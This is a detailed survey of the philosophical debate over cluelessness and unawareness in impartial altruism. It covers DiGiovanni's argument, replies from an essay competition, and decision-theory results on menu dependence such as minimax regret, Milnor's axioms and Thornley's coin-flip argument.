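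DiGiovanni adds that the known considerations are almost certainly a biased sample. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them, or that their friends and favourite authors discuss, and a movement's founders influence what later members think about. Some of these biases probably make a favoured project look too good and others too bad. DiGiovanni thinks that if an agent can't tell which effect is larger, assuming that they balance is as arbitrary as any other assumption.

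She could try to get rid of the catch-all by dividing the future into categories that cover every possibility. But ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, and each is still too broad to assign a value to. "Humans keep control, and AI systems are sentient" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, so she needs a smaller catch-all inside each category.

DiGiovanni also notes that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, or the reverse. For example, someone could think that building a highly capable AI quickly was the best protection against other disasters if they had never heard that such an AI might pursue aims its makers did not intend. DiGiovanni therefore expects more reversals.

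The writer Brian Tomasik draws a more hopeful lesson from history. He argues that an altruist in 1800 could have done well by promoting peace and careful reflection, despite having no idea what was coming. DiGiovanni replies that human welfare over the next two centuries still depended on fairly familiar social forces. The historical record also looks worse once farmed animals are counted, because the same stability and prosperity helped factory farming grow.

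Past reversals are good evidence against treating any current ranking as settled, but weaker evidence that every ranking is equally insecure. Magnus Vinding argues that reversals mostly affect specific projects, and that research and saving suffer less because they are partly meant to prepare for the next reversal. DiGiovanni replies that research and saving have side effects too. If a donor saves her money and others copy her, they may all miss an opportunity that won't come again. He admits that such worries can sound like nitpicking, but he thinks the effects on the far future could easily outweigh the intended benefit.

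### Whether unknown effects cancel

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, answers much as Greaves did about the old lady. He argues that untraceable harms and benefits cancel in expectation, which leaves the effects the agent can estimate. Greaves and MacAskill also argue more generally that people lack information about consequences under ordinary uncertainty too, and still manage to make trade-offs. They doubt that reasonable ranges are wide enough to matter. In their view, work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every probability function in any reasonable representor.

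DiGiovanni responds to the comparison with uncertainty by arguing that an uncertain agent, unlike an unaware one, can describe the outcomes she is trading off. He also argues that cancelling fails once the agent discovers something new. Even if the catch-all favoured neither option yesterday, today's news about digital minds should change the agent's view of it, and the reasons for becoming more pessimistic are unlikely to match exactly the reasons for becoming more optimistic.

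That second answer is incomplete. Someone can reasonably think a coin is fair and change her mind after ten heads in a row. Similarly, an agent could start by valuing the catch-all equally for both options and revise the figure with each discovery. But people have already made many discoveries since that balanced starting point, and nobody knows how far their estimates should have moved. MacAskill can still tell the agent to use whatever figure seems most reasonable to her now. She would then be relying on her judgement about the catch-all rather than on symmetry to cancel the effects.

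### Whether judgement is good enough

Gregory Lewis thinks judgement deserves some trust. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, so similar thinking should produce better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are best. Lewis thinks the agent should follow a guess that is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Forecasters can check their answers when the events happen, but nobody has checked a guess about an action's total consequences. DiGiovanni accepts that success in forecasting is weak evidence in favour of such guesses. But intuition may follow whatever ideas are interesting or popular, which is evidence against them. He sees no clear way to weigh the two, so a small advantage on one side doesn't settle the matter, just as a slightly larger sure payment didn't settle the choice about Troffaes's coin.

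Michael Dickens, in an entry for the competition, asks at what point we should stop trusting extrapolation from past forecasts. People already extrapolate from them to next year's politics, even though it will be new in many ways. Dickens sees no barrier to extrapolating much further with less confidence. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, but he sets the limit at the point where the ranking starts to depend on arbitrary ways of filling in the details.

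Ben West's entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a limit on computation. Chess makes this idea plausible, because no player can follow every line to the end of the game, yet good players still have justified preferences between moves. In a related reply, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people's failure to reason ideally doesn't change what ideal reasoning requires.

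DiGiovanni responds that a standard of rationality has to suit the agent's actual situation. An ideal reasoner might know what to make of the catch-all, but that doesn't help someone who has no idea what the ideal reasoner would conclude. The chess player is better placed, because thousands of finished games show which rough judgements tend to win. If unawareness is a limit on computation, the agent still needs some evidence that her shortcuts work, and there is hardly any for total consequences.

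### Exploitation by a series of trades

Other critics argue that it is irrational to leave two options unranked, however little the agent knows. Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends a version of the money pump, an argument that someone can lead an agent with certain preferences through a series of trades to a needless loss. Suppose a donor can't compare project A with project B. A slightly improved version of A is clearly better than plain A, but she can't compare it with B either. If she has the improved version, she may swap it for B and then swap B for plain A. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than she started with.

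The argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what is still ahead. DiGiovanni finds this assumption much less plausible than his normative premise. If the donor may consider what she has already given up, she can accept B and then refuse plain A.

This does protect her from the loss, but it makes her choice between B and plain A depend on her past. Another donor with the same beliefs and the same two options could reasonably take plain A. That is odd but may be tolerable. In any case, the threat of exploitation is not evidence about whether A or B would do more good.

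### Deference to a better-informed self

Caspar Hare (2010) found a different problem with unranked options. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two envelopes gets prize A and which gets prize B, and the agent can't compare the prizes. Someone then adds a dollar to the left envelope. Treating the values as amounts of money, the expected values on every probability function are:

left envelope: ½A + ½B + 1

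right envelope: ½A + ½B

The left envelope is better by a dollar on every function, so the agent should take it. But she also knows that if she looked inside, she would find either A plus a dollar on the left and B on the right, or B plus a dollar on the left and A on the right. If a dollar isn't enough to settle the comparison between A and B, she would have no preference in either case. So she prefers the left envelope now, even though she is certain that she wouldn't if she were better informed.

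Many philosophers think people should defer to their better-informed selves. Christian Tarsney and colleagues (2025) give another argument of this kind against leaving options unranked. DiGiovanni replies that such principles don't address the question in his normative premise, which is whether A or B has better expected consequences. He is right that an altruist can't use them to work out which of two charities does more good. But Hare's case is meant to show that having no ranking conflicts with something else that seems rational. The agent has to give up deference, the preference for the extra dollar, or the idea that she may leave A and B unranked, and DiGiovanni doesn't show that the last is the most secure.

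### Ignoring unawareness

Toby Crisford, in his competition entry *A case for ignoring unawareness*, is among those who reply that the agent should ignore the missing possibilities and act anyway. Some readers of DiGiovanni's summary put this as a wager. They argue that if DiGiovanni is right, impartial altruism gives no guidance, so an altruist loses nothing by acting as though he were wrong.

An altruist who takes the wager may lose something if she has other values. Someone who gave up time with her family to work on a global cause did so because she expected the work to do more good. If she has no justified view about whether it will, her reasons to be with her family may determine what she should do. The wager is more attractive to an altruist with few competing commitments. Knowing how to weigh moral outlooks against each other would help, but that is also disputed.

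Leaving out the possibilities nobody has thought of wouldn't restore the rankings. The example of the three futures has no catch-all, and the agent still can't rank the project above doing nothing, because she can value the listed futures only roughly.

### Graded preference

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Vinding shared second place with a writer using the name Impartial Partially. The other published entries include an impossibility result by Pedro Afonso.

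Vinding objects that the maximality rule gives too much power to a single function that differs from the rest. He imagines an action whose expected effect, depending on the function, ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group of victims. The rule permits doing nothing, but if a tiny piece of new evidence removes the nanosecond, it suddenly requires the action. Vinding finds it more plausible that justification comes in degrees.

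He offers a simple formula as an illustration and says that better ones may exist. If A is better than B on every function, the agent fully prefers A. If neither is better on every function, the degree to which she should favour A is:

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

The result lies between −1 and 1. The AI project's value ranges from −0.15 to 3.4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. The midpoint of the project's range is 1.625 and half the width is 1.775, so the formula favours the project to a degree of about 0.92.

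The formula gives a less comfortable answer for the choice between bednets and granting a wish in Kollin and colleagues. The wish has an expected value of 6, and the value of the nets depends on how likely resources are to run out if the nets are chosen. The last row below uses the paper's range, and the other rows vary it.

| Probability that resources run out, with nets | Expected value of nets | Degree to which the formula favours nets |
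|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0 to 30 | 0.60 |
| 20% to 50% | −15 to 30 | 0.07 |
| 20% to 54% | −21 to 30 | −0.06 |
| 30% to 80% | −60 to 15 | −0.76 |

Under the maximality rule the donor may choose either charity in all four rows. Under the formula she should choose nets in the first two and the wish in the others, so the ends of the range matter a great deal. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges and a co-author of the bracketing paper, made this his main objection. He thinks the boundaries of a representor are in practice so fuzzy that an agent couldn't even say to what degree one option is better. Vinding replies that the degrees can be vague too. Moving the boundary from 50 to 54 per cent changes the degree only slightly, from 0.07 to −0.06, so the options come out close in both rows. This is a fair defence of the formula near zero, but it doesn't help the donor decide whether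 she is near zero or in the last row.

Clifton also points out that the formula can reverse a ranking when the same background prospect is added to both options. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions, under which the background prospect has expected values of −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
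| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A leads at first, but B leads once the background is included, even though the background is the same for both. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the agent is comparing total prospects and the background affects the two ranges differently. But the reversal is a serious problem for anyone working with an incomplete model, because this formula doesn't let them leave out what the options have in common, as they normally could. Clifton instead suggests using the midpoint of the differences between the options. This avoids the reversal, but with three options it can rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

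Andreas Mogensen, another judge, was unsure what a degree of preference would be. Whether A should be preferred to B looks like a yes-or-no question. An agent could treat the degree as a measure of how strongly her reasons favour A, but she would still need to know what degree is enough to act on when other values count against A.

### Bracketing person by person

*Impartial Partially* keeps the maximality rule for each person's prospects and changes the order in which the agent adds them up. Bracketing comes in two forms. In the bottom-up form, the agent considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the top-down form, the agent looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better overall.

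Kollin and colleagues use a case with three people to separate them. The outcome depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option and event | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, event doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, event doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

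A is certainly better for person 1. It is better for person 2 only if the event's probability is above two thirds, and for person 3 only if it is below one third, so the agent is clueless about which option is better for either of them. Bottom-up bracketing sets these two people aside and chooses A. But B gives a higher total whether or not the event happens. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up form for this reason and prefer the top-down form, which treats the three people as one group and chooses B.

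Impartial Partially argues that they drew the wrong conclusion. If altruistic reasons come from individual people, the agent should consider each person's prospects before adding anything up. Person 1 can object to B, but neither of the others can object to A, given what the agent knows. A higher total doesn't help person 1, and on this view it doesn't justify overriding the only clear complaint.

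Mogensen objects that the answer depends on how the agent picks out people. If she uses the name Twiggy for whoever would receive 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who has a clear complaint against it. DiGiovanni found the essay's approach persuasive and moved towards bottom-up bracketing, though he thinks altruistic reasons more plausibly come from moments in people's lives than from whole lives.

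A case from Crisford, raised in the discussion of the essay, somewhat supports that suggestion. An action gets someone a tasty snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will probably injure a stranger in a hundred years. It also has large effects on the distant future that might help or harm the stranger. The agent therefore can't tell whether the action is good or bad for the stranger overall, so person-by-person bracketing ignores the injury and recommends the snack. If moments count separately, the injury stays in the calculation because the action is clearly bad for that moment. Impartial Partially accepts that moments might be the right unit, and adds that rules against harming people would forbid leaving the glass there in any case.

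Neither version is likely to help much with the far future. A donation changes who will exist, so it is clearly good for possible people who will have happy lives only if it goes ahead, and clearly bad for those who will suffer only if it does. Bracketing doesn't remove these people, because the donation's effect on each of them is clear. The agent must again weigh two enormous groups against each other. One could reply that someone who never exists has no level of welfare, so existence can't be better for them. But this would also mean setting aside people whose lives would be full of suffering, which Impartial Partially does not accept.

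### What the judges concluded

Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the competition. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges saw promise in the winning essays but that their minds had "not been significantly changed". They withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open.

All three judges had already published work defending or developing the case for cluelessness, and DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own argument. They knew the details better than almost anyone, so they were well placed to notice a reply that failed. But their verdict is weak evidence of how a philosopher already sceptical of representors or the maximality rule would judge the argument.

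### How far the argument reaches

DiGiovanni's case is strongest against confident estimates of what a project will do for everyone who will ever live. Such estimates depend on events without precedent, nobody can check them, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. Showing that no impartial preference is ever justified is much harder. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, argues that one is justified in at least some contrived situations. Hare's envelopes are a simple example, if the choice of envelope has no other effects. The agent can't compare the prizes, but by DiGiovanni's own rule she should take the envelope with the extra dollar. Real choices are never this simple, but the example shows that the conclusion depends on facts about those choices and can't follow from unawareness alone.

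Buhler also asks where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. DiGiovanni's two conditions for trusting a best guess are that the agent understands the mechanisms that produce the outcome and has a record of success in similar cases. Someone treating a headache or choosing a present for an old friend meets both. Many things might happen that she hasn't thought of, but she has good reason to think they won't usually change which option is best for her purpose.

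Vinding doubts that the maximality rule can draw this line, because strange possibilities affect small choices too. Someone who takes ordinary safety precautions might, for all she knows, be living in a simulation that punishes caution. If even one function in her representor gives enough weight to such ideas, the rule no longer requires her to take precautions. If none does, there must be some slightly longer time horizon at which a clear preference abruptly becomes no preference. DiGiovanni can reply that this person has good grounds for leaving the strange functions out, because precautions have a long record of preventing injuries.

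A narrow aim doesn't always come with such a record. DiGiovanni thinks he may well be clueless about how his actions affect his own and his family's lifetime welfare, a far smaller matter than the future of the cosmos. An agency that has to keep people away from buried nuclear waste for ten thousand years has an even simpler aim. It understands very well how the waste decays, but it can't know who will dig there or why, and no agency has ever completed the task.

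## Theorems on how a missing option changes the choice

An agency burying nuclear waste may also overlook a better method, as the conservationist with the prickly pear overlooked a targeted chemical. Under some rules for choosing, omitting an option can change the choice even if the agent would never take that option. Decision theorists have worked out which rules have this property and what an agent has to give up to avoid them.

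### Property alpha

The set of options considered in a choice is its menu. Most theories of rational choice require that someone who chooses an option from a menu would still choose it after some of the unchosen options had gone. A diner who picks salmon over lamb and risotto shouldn't switch to lamb because the kitchen has run out of risotto. The economist Amartya Sen named this requirement property alpha, and others call it Chernoff's condition, after the statistician Herman Chernoff. If C(S) stands for the options an agent would choose from a menu S, and T is a smaller menu taken from S, the condition is:

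if x is in C(S) and x is in T, then x is in C(T)

In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) call it the weakest of the standard consistency conditions they consider, and highly plausible at first sight.

Alpha also limits how an agent's choice can change when an omitted option comes to light. Suppose she has chosen A over B and then learns of C. If she switched to B, alpha would imply that she should have been willing to choose B before she knew of C. So she has to keep A or move to C. An agent whose choices satisfy alpha can therefore handle a possible omission by checking whether the new option is better than the one she has already chosen.

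### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Minimax regret breaks this condition. An option's regret in a state is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff that any option on the menu offers in that state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Savage and the economist Jürg Niehans proposed it around 1950, and it appeals partly because it needs no probabilities.

In the following example, the agent first considers only A and B, and then learns about C.

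| Option | Payoffs in states 1 and 2 | Regrets without C | Largest | Regrets with C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 2 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 0 and 8 | 8 |
| B | 4 and 5 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 and 10 | | | 8 and 0 | 8 |

Adding C switches her choice from A to B, although the payoffs of A and B stay the same. C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 10, so the regret of both A and B there rises by 5. A's largest regret was in state 2, so it rises by 5 too. B's largest regret was in state 1, so most of the increase in state 2 doesn't affect it.

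The agent still chooses A if C's payoff in state 2 is less than 6, and she chooses C if it is more than 13. If the payoff is between 6 and 13, adding C makes her switch from A to B. She therefore can't rule out a change in her choice by checking only for options that would beat A.

She can still ignore many omissions. An omitted option affects minimax regret only if it would be best in at least one state, because otherwise it doesn't change the payoffs that regret is measured against. Someone using the rule should therefore look for options that would do extremely well in some state, however badly they do in others.

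Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives an example in which such an option makes a robot less careful. The robot is delivering 1,000 cupcakes and falls down some stairs, breaking either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in either case, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999, respectively. The largest regret is 10,000 for carrying on or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks.

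Halpern and Leung then add a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on. Its largest regret is 20,000, so the robot won't take it. But the gamble raises the best payoff when only one cupcake is broken to 20,000, which raises the largest regret for checking to 14,999. The largest regret for carrying on is still 10,000, so the robot now carries on without looking in the box.

Two other common rules rank A and B in the same order whether or not C is available. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst payoff, ranks B above A in the first example because B guarantees 4 and A only 2. Expected value gives each option a number that doesn't depend on the other options. If state 1 has a probability of 60 per cent, A is worth 5.6, B 4.4 and C 4. At 40 per cent, A is worth 4.4, B 4.6 and C 6. C is the best choice in the second case, but adding it doesn't change the order of A and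 B in either case.

### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor asked which general principles each of these rules satisfies when the agent has no probabilities at all. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, treated the problem as a game against an opponent with no aims of its own, and theorists usually cite the axioms from the version published in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list those that single out maximin:

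| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options, with no cycles |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the options or the states changes nothing |
| Domination | An option that pays more in every state ranks higher |
| Continuity | A strict ranking survives small enough changes in the payoffs |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing |
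| Convexity | Randomising between two equally ranked options is no worse than taking either |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option doesn't change the order of the others |

Symmetry and column duplication together express complete ignorance of how likely the states are. They rule out giving every state the same probability. If the two states each get a probability of one half, A is worth 5 and B 4.5. But if the agent splits state 2 into "state 2 on a weekday" and "state 2 at a weekend", each of the three states gets a probability of one third. A is then worth 4 and B about 4.67, so B now ranks above A only because the agent described the same possibilities in more detail.

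The row adjunction axiom protects an agent from omitted options. Milnor proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies it along with the other six axioms. So if she knows nothing about probabilities and wants full protection from omitted options, she must judge each option by its worst payoff alone. She would have to prefer a sure payoff of 5 to an option paying 4 in one state and 1,000 in the other.

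Minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of row adjunction, which covers only added options that aren't uniquely best in any state. Milnor needed a further axiom to single out minimax regret, which Puppe and Schlag replace with a standard one called independence. Roughly, independence requires that giving every option the same background prospect not change their order. Maximin violates this axiom, as the first example shows if the agent receives an extra 10 in state 2 whatever she does. A then pays 8 and 12, and B pays 4 and 15. Maximin now selects A instead of B, but the regrets don't change.

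| Rule | Can adding an option change the order of A and B? | Can adding a shared background change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No |

An agent without probabilities who uses one of these rules therefore has to decide which kind of omission worries her more. Maximin suits an agent who might have missed options but knows her background circumstances well. Minimax regret suits one who has a complete list of options but doesn't know what else will happen to her regardless of her choice. Expected value is safe against both kinds of omission, but it needs probabilities, and if she invents them, her choice depends on made-up numbers.

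Puppe and Schlag also find that the theorems rely on an assumption Milnor left implicit, that the same payoffs are possible in every state. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, but 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. A rule that ignores the recession and looks only at the worst payoff in the boom also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms. Milnor's proof adds options to the table, but the ones it needs don't exist here, because the firm can't earn 20 in a recession. The theorems still hold if the payoff ranges overlap enough and the agent also accepts a version of independence.

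### Menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity

With a single probability function, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value. The reason is a simple subtraction:

expected regret of A = expected best payoff − expected value of A

The expected best payoff is the average, over the states, of the highest payoff on the menu in each state. It is the same for every option, so it can't affect how the options rank. Adding an option may raise it, but by the same amount for all of them.

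This no longer works if the agent has a set of probability functions and judges each option by its worst expected regret across the set. In the cupcake case, one function assigns probability 1 to one cupcake being broken, and the other assigns probability 1 to ten being broken. The new gamble raises the expected best payoff from 10,000 to 20,000 under the first function and leaves it at 0 under the second. This raises the worst expected regret of checking more than that of carrying on, because carrying on had no regret under the first function before the gamble was added.

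Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this link to define perceived ambiguity, roughly uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Stoye identifies it with choices that fail independence of irrelevant alternatives, another name for the kind of protection that row adjunction gives. An observer can therefore test for ambiguity in a minimax regret agent by adding options to the menu and seeing whether the order of the others changes, without asking her how vague her beliefs are.

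Evidence can remove this dependence. Halpern and Leung give each probability function a weight, which falls if the function predicts the agent's observations less well than the others do. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten falls from 1 to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret for carrying on is now about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot prefers carrying on to checking with or without the extra gamble. With enough evidence of this kind, the rule approaches ordinary expected value.

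### When the menu itself matters

Menu dependence can arise without ambiguity or bad reasoning. In an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant can have fish or steak and orders the fish. When the waiter returns to say that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the customer switches to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he likes steak only if the kitchen knows how to cook it.

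His choices violate alpha, but nothing is wrong with them. Suppose fish is worth 5 to him in either kind of restaurant, while steak is worth 8 in a good one and 0 in a bad one. If he thinks the restaurant is as likely to be good as bad, steak has an expected value of 4 and he should order fish. Once he knows the restaurant is good, steak is worth 8, so he should order it. A table with states for the quality of the restaurant would show an ordinary change of mind after new evidence.

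The evidence comes from the waiter's report, not from merely thinking of another option. If the customer had realised that he could skip dinner and eat an apple at home, he would have gained an option but learned nothing about the steak. So an agent who notices an omission should ask how she came to notice it and whether that is evidence about the options she already had.

A new option can also change what it means to choose an old one. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, because taking the only apple would be rude. If there were two apples, he would take one. The second apple makes it polite to take an apple, but it doesn't change what he knows about how the first one tastes.

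Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices to the person's aims, values or norms. Alpha might be saved by describing the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general version of this repair, in which choosing an option from one menu counts as the same as choosing it from another only if the two choices don't differ in any way the agent cares about. But they agree that Sen's argument still holds, because someone has to know what the agent cares about before deciding which choices count as the same. If every change of menu created new options, no set of choices could violate alpha.

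Another case from Luce and Raiffa helps to answer whether minimax regret is reasonable in this sense. An arbitrator proposes a settlement between two parties, then learns that some of the outcomes one party might have hoped for were never possible. Under the original settlement, that party would now get the most it could, while the other would still fall short. The arbitrator changes the settlement so that both are somewhat disappointed. Comparing what people get with the best they could have had is a recognisable idea of fairness, and it requires referring to the menu.

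An agent choosing between A, B and C on her own behalf has no such reason. She learns nothing about A or B from C, and their payoffs haven't changed. If missing C's payoff of 10 would pain her, that pain belongs in the payoffs of A and B. If it wouldn't, she needs some other reason for measuring A and B against an option she doesn't want. She might say that, without probabilities, the best available measure of a mistake is how far it falls short of what was possible. That view is defensible, but it means that an incomplete menu gives her the wrong measure, so she should be less confident in the result than a maximin agent would be.

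### Options that are never best

Beliefs too vague to be represented by a single probability function lead to a different problem with menus. E-admissibility, which came up earlier in connection with Mogensen's charity example, is a stricter rival to the maximality rule. It permits an option only if that option has the highest expected value under at least one of the probability functions that represent the beliefs.

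The two rules can disagree when there are more than two options, because maximality compares options in pairs while E-admissibility compares each option with all the others together. Both satisfy alpha, so adding a new option may rule out an old one but never makes a forbidden one permissible. Under maximality, a new option rules out an old one only if it beats it on every function, whereas under E-admissibility two new options can together rule out an old one that neither could rule out alone.

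B is an example. If state 1 has probability p, the expected values are 2 + 6p for A, 5 − p for B and 10 − 10p for C. B is better than A only if p is below three sevenths, and better than C only if p is above five ninths, so it is never the best of the three. If the representor includes every value of p from 0 to 1, B is permissible under maximality but not under E-admissibility. But B is the best option under minimax regret.

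B ranked first only because the menu omitted lotteries between A and C. If the agent takes A with 60 per cent probability and C otherwise, she expects 4.8 in state 1 and 5.2 in state 2, which is better than B in both. B would also be rejected under minimax regret if she could randomise, because an even lottery between A and C has a maximum regret of 4.

### Thornley's coin flip

Elliott Thornley's prize-winning essay of 2026 uses lotteries like this against DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. Thornley imagines a proposition X about which the agent is so clueless that her representor includes probabilities below 1 per cent and above 99 per cent. One option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for sure. She can also flip a fair coin to decide which of the two bets to take. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

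| Probability of X | Bet on true | Bet on false | One life for sure | Coin flip between the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 99.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 99.5% | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

Neither bet is better than the sure option on every function. By DiGiovanni's normative premise, the agent therefore has no justified preference for either bet over saving one life. Thornley finds this hard to believe because, on every function, at least one bet does far better than the sure option. If only the consequences matter, choosing the sure option seems wrong even without a coin. This part of the argument relies on intuition, and it doesn't establish which bet the agent should prefer, since the two are exactly symmetrical.

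The coin makes the argument much stronger. The flip has an expected value of 50 lives on every function, so by DiGiovanni's standard the agent should prefer it to saving one life. This contradicts the conclusion that nobody is ever justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, at least if real choices include options like the sure life.

Thornley appeals to a general result that the economist David Pearce proved in 1984. If an option doesn't have the highest expected value on any function in the representor, some lottery over the other options is better than it on every function. The proof is easier to follow as a game. The agent picks a lottery and tries to do better than the option in question, and an opponent picks a probability function and tries to stop her. Whichever function the opponent picks, some option on the menu is ahead. The minimax theorem for such games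 says that it makes no difference who moves first, so there must be one lottery that is ahead whatever the opponent does:

highest guaranteed lead from a lottery = lowest lead the opponent can force > 0

The result holds for a finite menu if the representor is closed and includes every average of the functions in it. Without the second condition, the result can fail. Suppose the representor contains only two functions, one on which X is certainly true and one on which X is certainly false, and the sure option saves 60 lives. The sure option isn't the best on either function, but no lottery between the bets saves more than 50 on both.

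The result implies that maximality and E-admissibility exclude the same options when an agent can choose any lottery she likes, as Troffaes had noted. Splitting a gift between bednets and family planning ruled out granting wishes in the same way, although the split guarantees a mixture of results and a coin flip gives one only in expectation.

### Objections to the coin flip

Jesse Clifton objects that the agent's preference for the coin flip won't last. She prefers flipping to saving one life for sure, but she knows that once the coin lands she will hold one of the two bets, and she prefers neither bet to saving one life. Clifton thinks a good theory should never require someone to prefer a lottery between two options to a third option when she prefers neither of the two to the third. Clifton considers it unfortunate that the dominance rule requires this, but admits to having no replacement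 without serious problems of its own.

Fairness may provide a counterexample. Someone who can help either Amy or Bobby might have no preference between them and still prefer to toss a coin, because that gives each a chance. But the coin flip in Thornley's case is supposed to save more lives in expectation, not to be fair. The agent could also answer Clifton by treating the flip and the bet as a single plan. She would then have to take the bet after the coin landed because she had planned to, not because she preferred it at that point.

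One commenter suggested enlarging the representor until the preference for the flip disappears. The added functions would include one on which X has a probability of 0.5 per cent if the coin lands heads and 99.5 per cent if it lands tails. On that function, someone who bets on true after heads and on false after tails expects to save only half a life. This protects the agent from changing her mind, but it requires a function on which a fair coin strongly predicts the answer to an unrelated question. Thornley objects that no amount of reflection could lead the agent to believe that. A defender can reply that the extra functions describe how she should choose, not what she believes, but then the functions need a justification other than her evidence.

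Another objection concerns lotteries that the agent hasn't thought of. A commenter argued that an option is impermissible only if a better one is actually available, so proving mathematically that some lottery would be better isn't enough. Pearce's result doesn't identify the lottery. In a real choice, it might spread small probabilities over an enormous number of actions, and the agent could perform it only by luck.

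Thornley answers with a case in which someone can choose A or B, and neither is better than the other on every function. She remembers considering this choice before and finding a third option that was better than B on every function but not better than A. She can't remember what it was. Thornley thinks it would be wrong for her to choose B. The commenter shared the intuition but doubted the assumption that there is one true menu from which people recall different parts.

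The intuition may come from what she learns about B from the memory. If the memory suggests that B has a weakness she has forgotten, she has new evidence, like the customer in the restaurant. If she learns nothing from it about what A or B would achieve, it is harder to see why B should be worse for being inferior to something she can't do. She does have a different kind of reason to choose A, which is that she can then be sure she hasn't picked an option she knows to be inferior.

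That is close to the advice Thornley gives. If an option alone has the highest expected value on some probability function, no lottery can beat it on every function, because all of its rivals do worse on that one. To find such an option without searching for complicated lotteries, an agent can pick a probability function she finds reasonable, work out which option has the highest expected value on it, and make a small adjustment if there is a tie. Thornley concludes that clueless agents are almost back where they started, maximising expected value on some function.

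This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the agent may use one function today and a quite different one tomorrow. Thornley later agreed that it might have been an overstatement. If the only options are bednets and wishes, each is best on some function, so the advice gives the donor no more guidance than Mogensen did. Clifton adds a case in which A is excellent by common-sense moral standards but never has the highest expected value, while B and C are each the best on one function and terrible on another. It would be odd to forbid A in favor of B or C. Thornley replies that the argument concerns only what impartial consequences recommend, and that A may still be permissible when the agent takes other moral views into account.

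### The failure of the flanking variants test

To refute DiGiovanni's conclusion about real choices, Thornley needed a real action that is not the best on any function, and proposed giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. A donor could also give $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to imagine reflection alone convincing her that exactly $5 was better than both. Thornley called these nearby amounts flanking variants and recommended comparing an action with its variants as a general test.

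A commenter pointed out that the argument shows at most that $5 isn't better than both neighbouring gifts. Pearce's result rules out $5 only if, on every function, some other option is better. If a cent makes no difference, the three gifts are tied, and $5 could be a joint best choice.

Thornley conceded the point and explained the mistake. The test assumed that an option is inferior to some lottery if the option is never the single best and is sometimes worse than the best. A sure option that saves 50 lives is a counterexample. It ties with the two bets when X has a probability of 50 per cent, and one of the bets does better on every other probability function. But no lottery between the bets is at least as good as the sure option on every function and better on some. An even coin flip between the bets only equals the sure option, and any other lottery does worse at one end of the range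 of probabilities.

The replacement is to ask directly whether the donor could, on reflection, judge that giving $5 is at least tied for best among all her available actions. Thornley still thinks she could not, but calls this "a much harder test to run". The donor has to compare the gift with everything else she could do, including things she hasn't thought of. The coin flip remains a sound example of a justified preference in an invented case. It is still an open question whether everyday choices contain options like the sure life.

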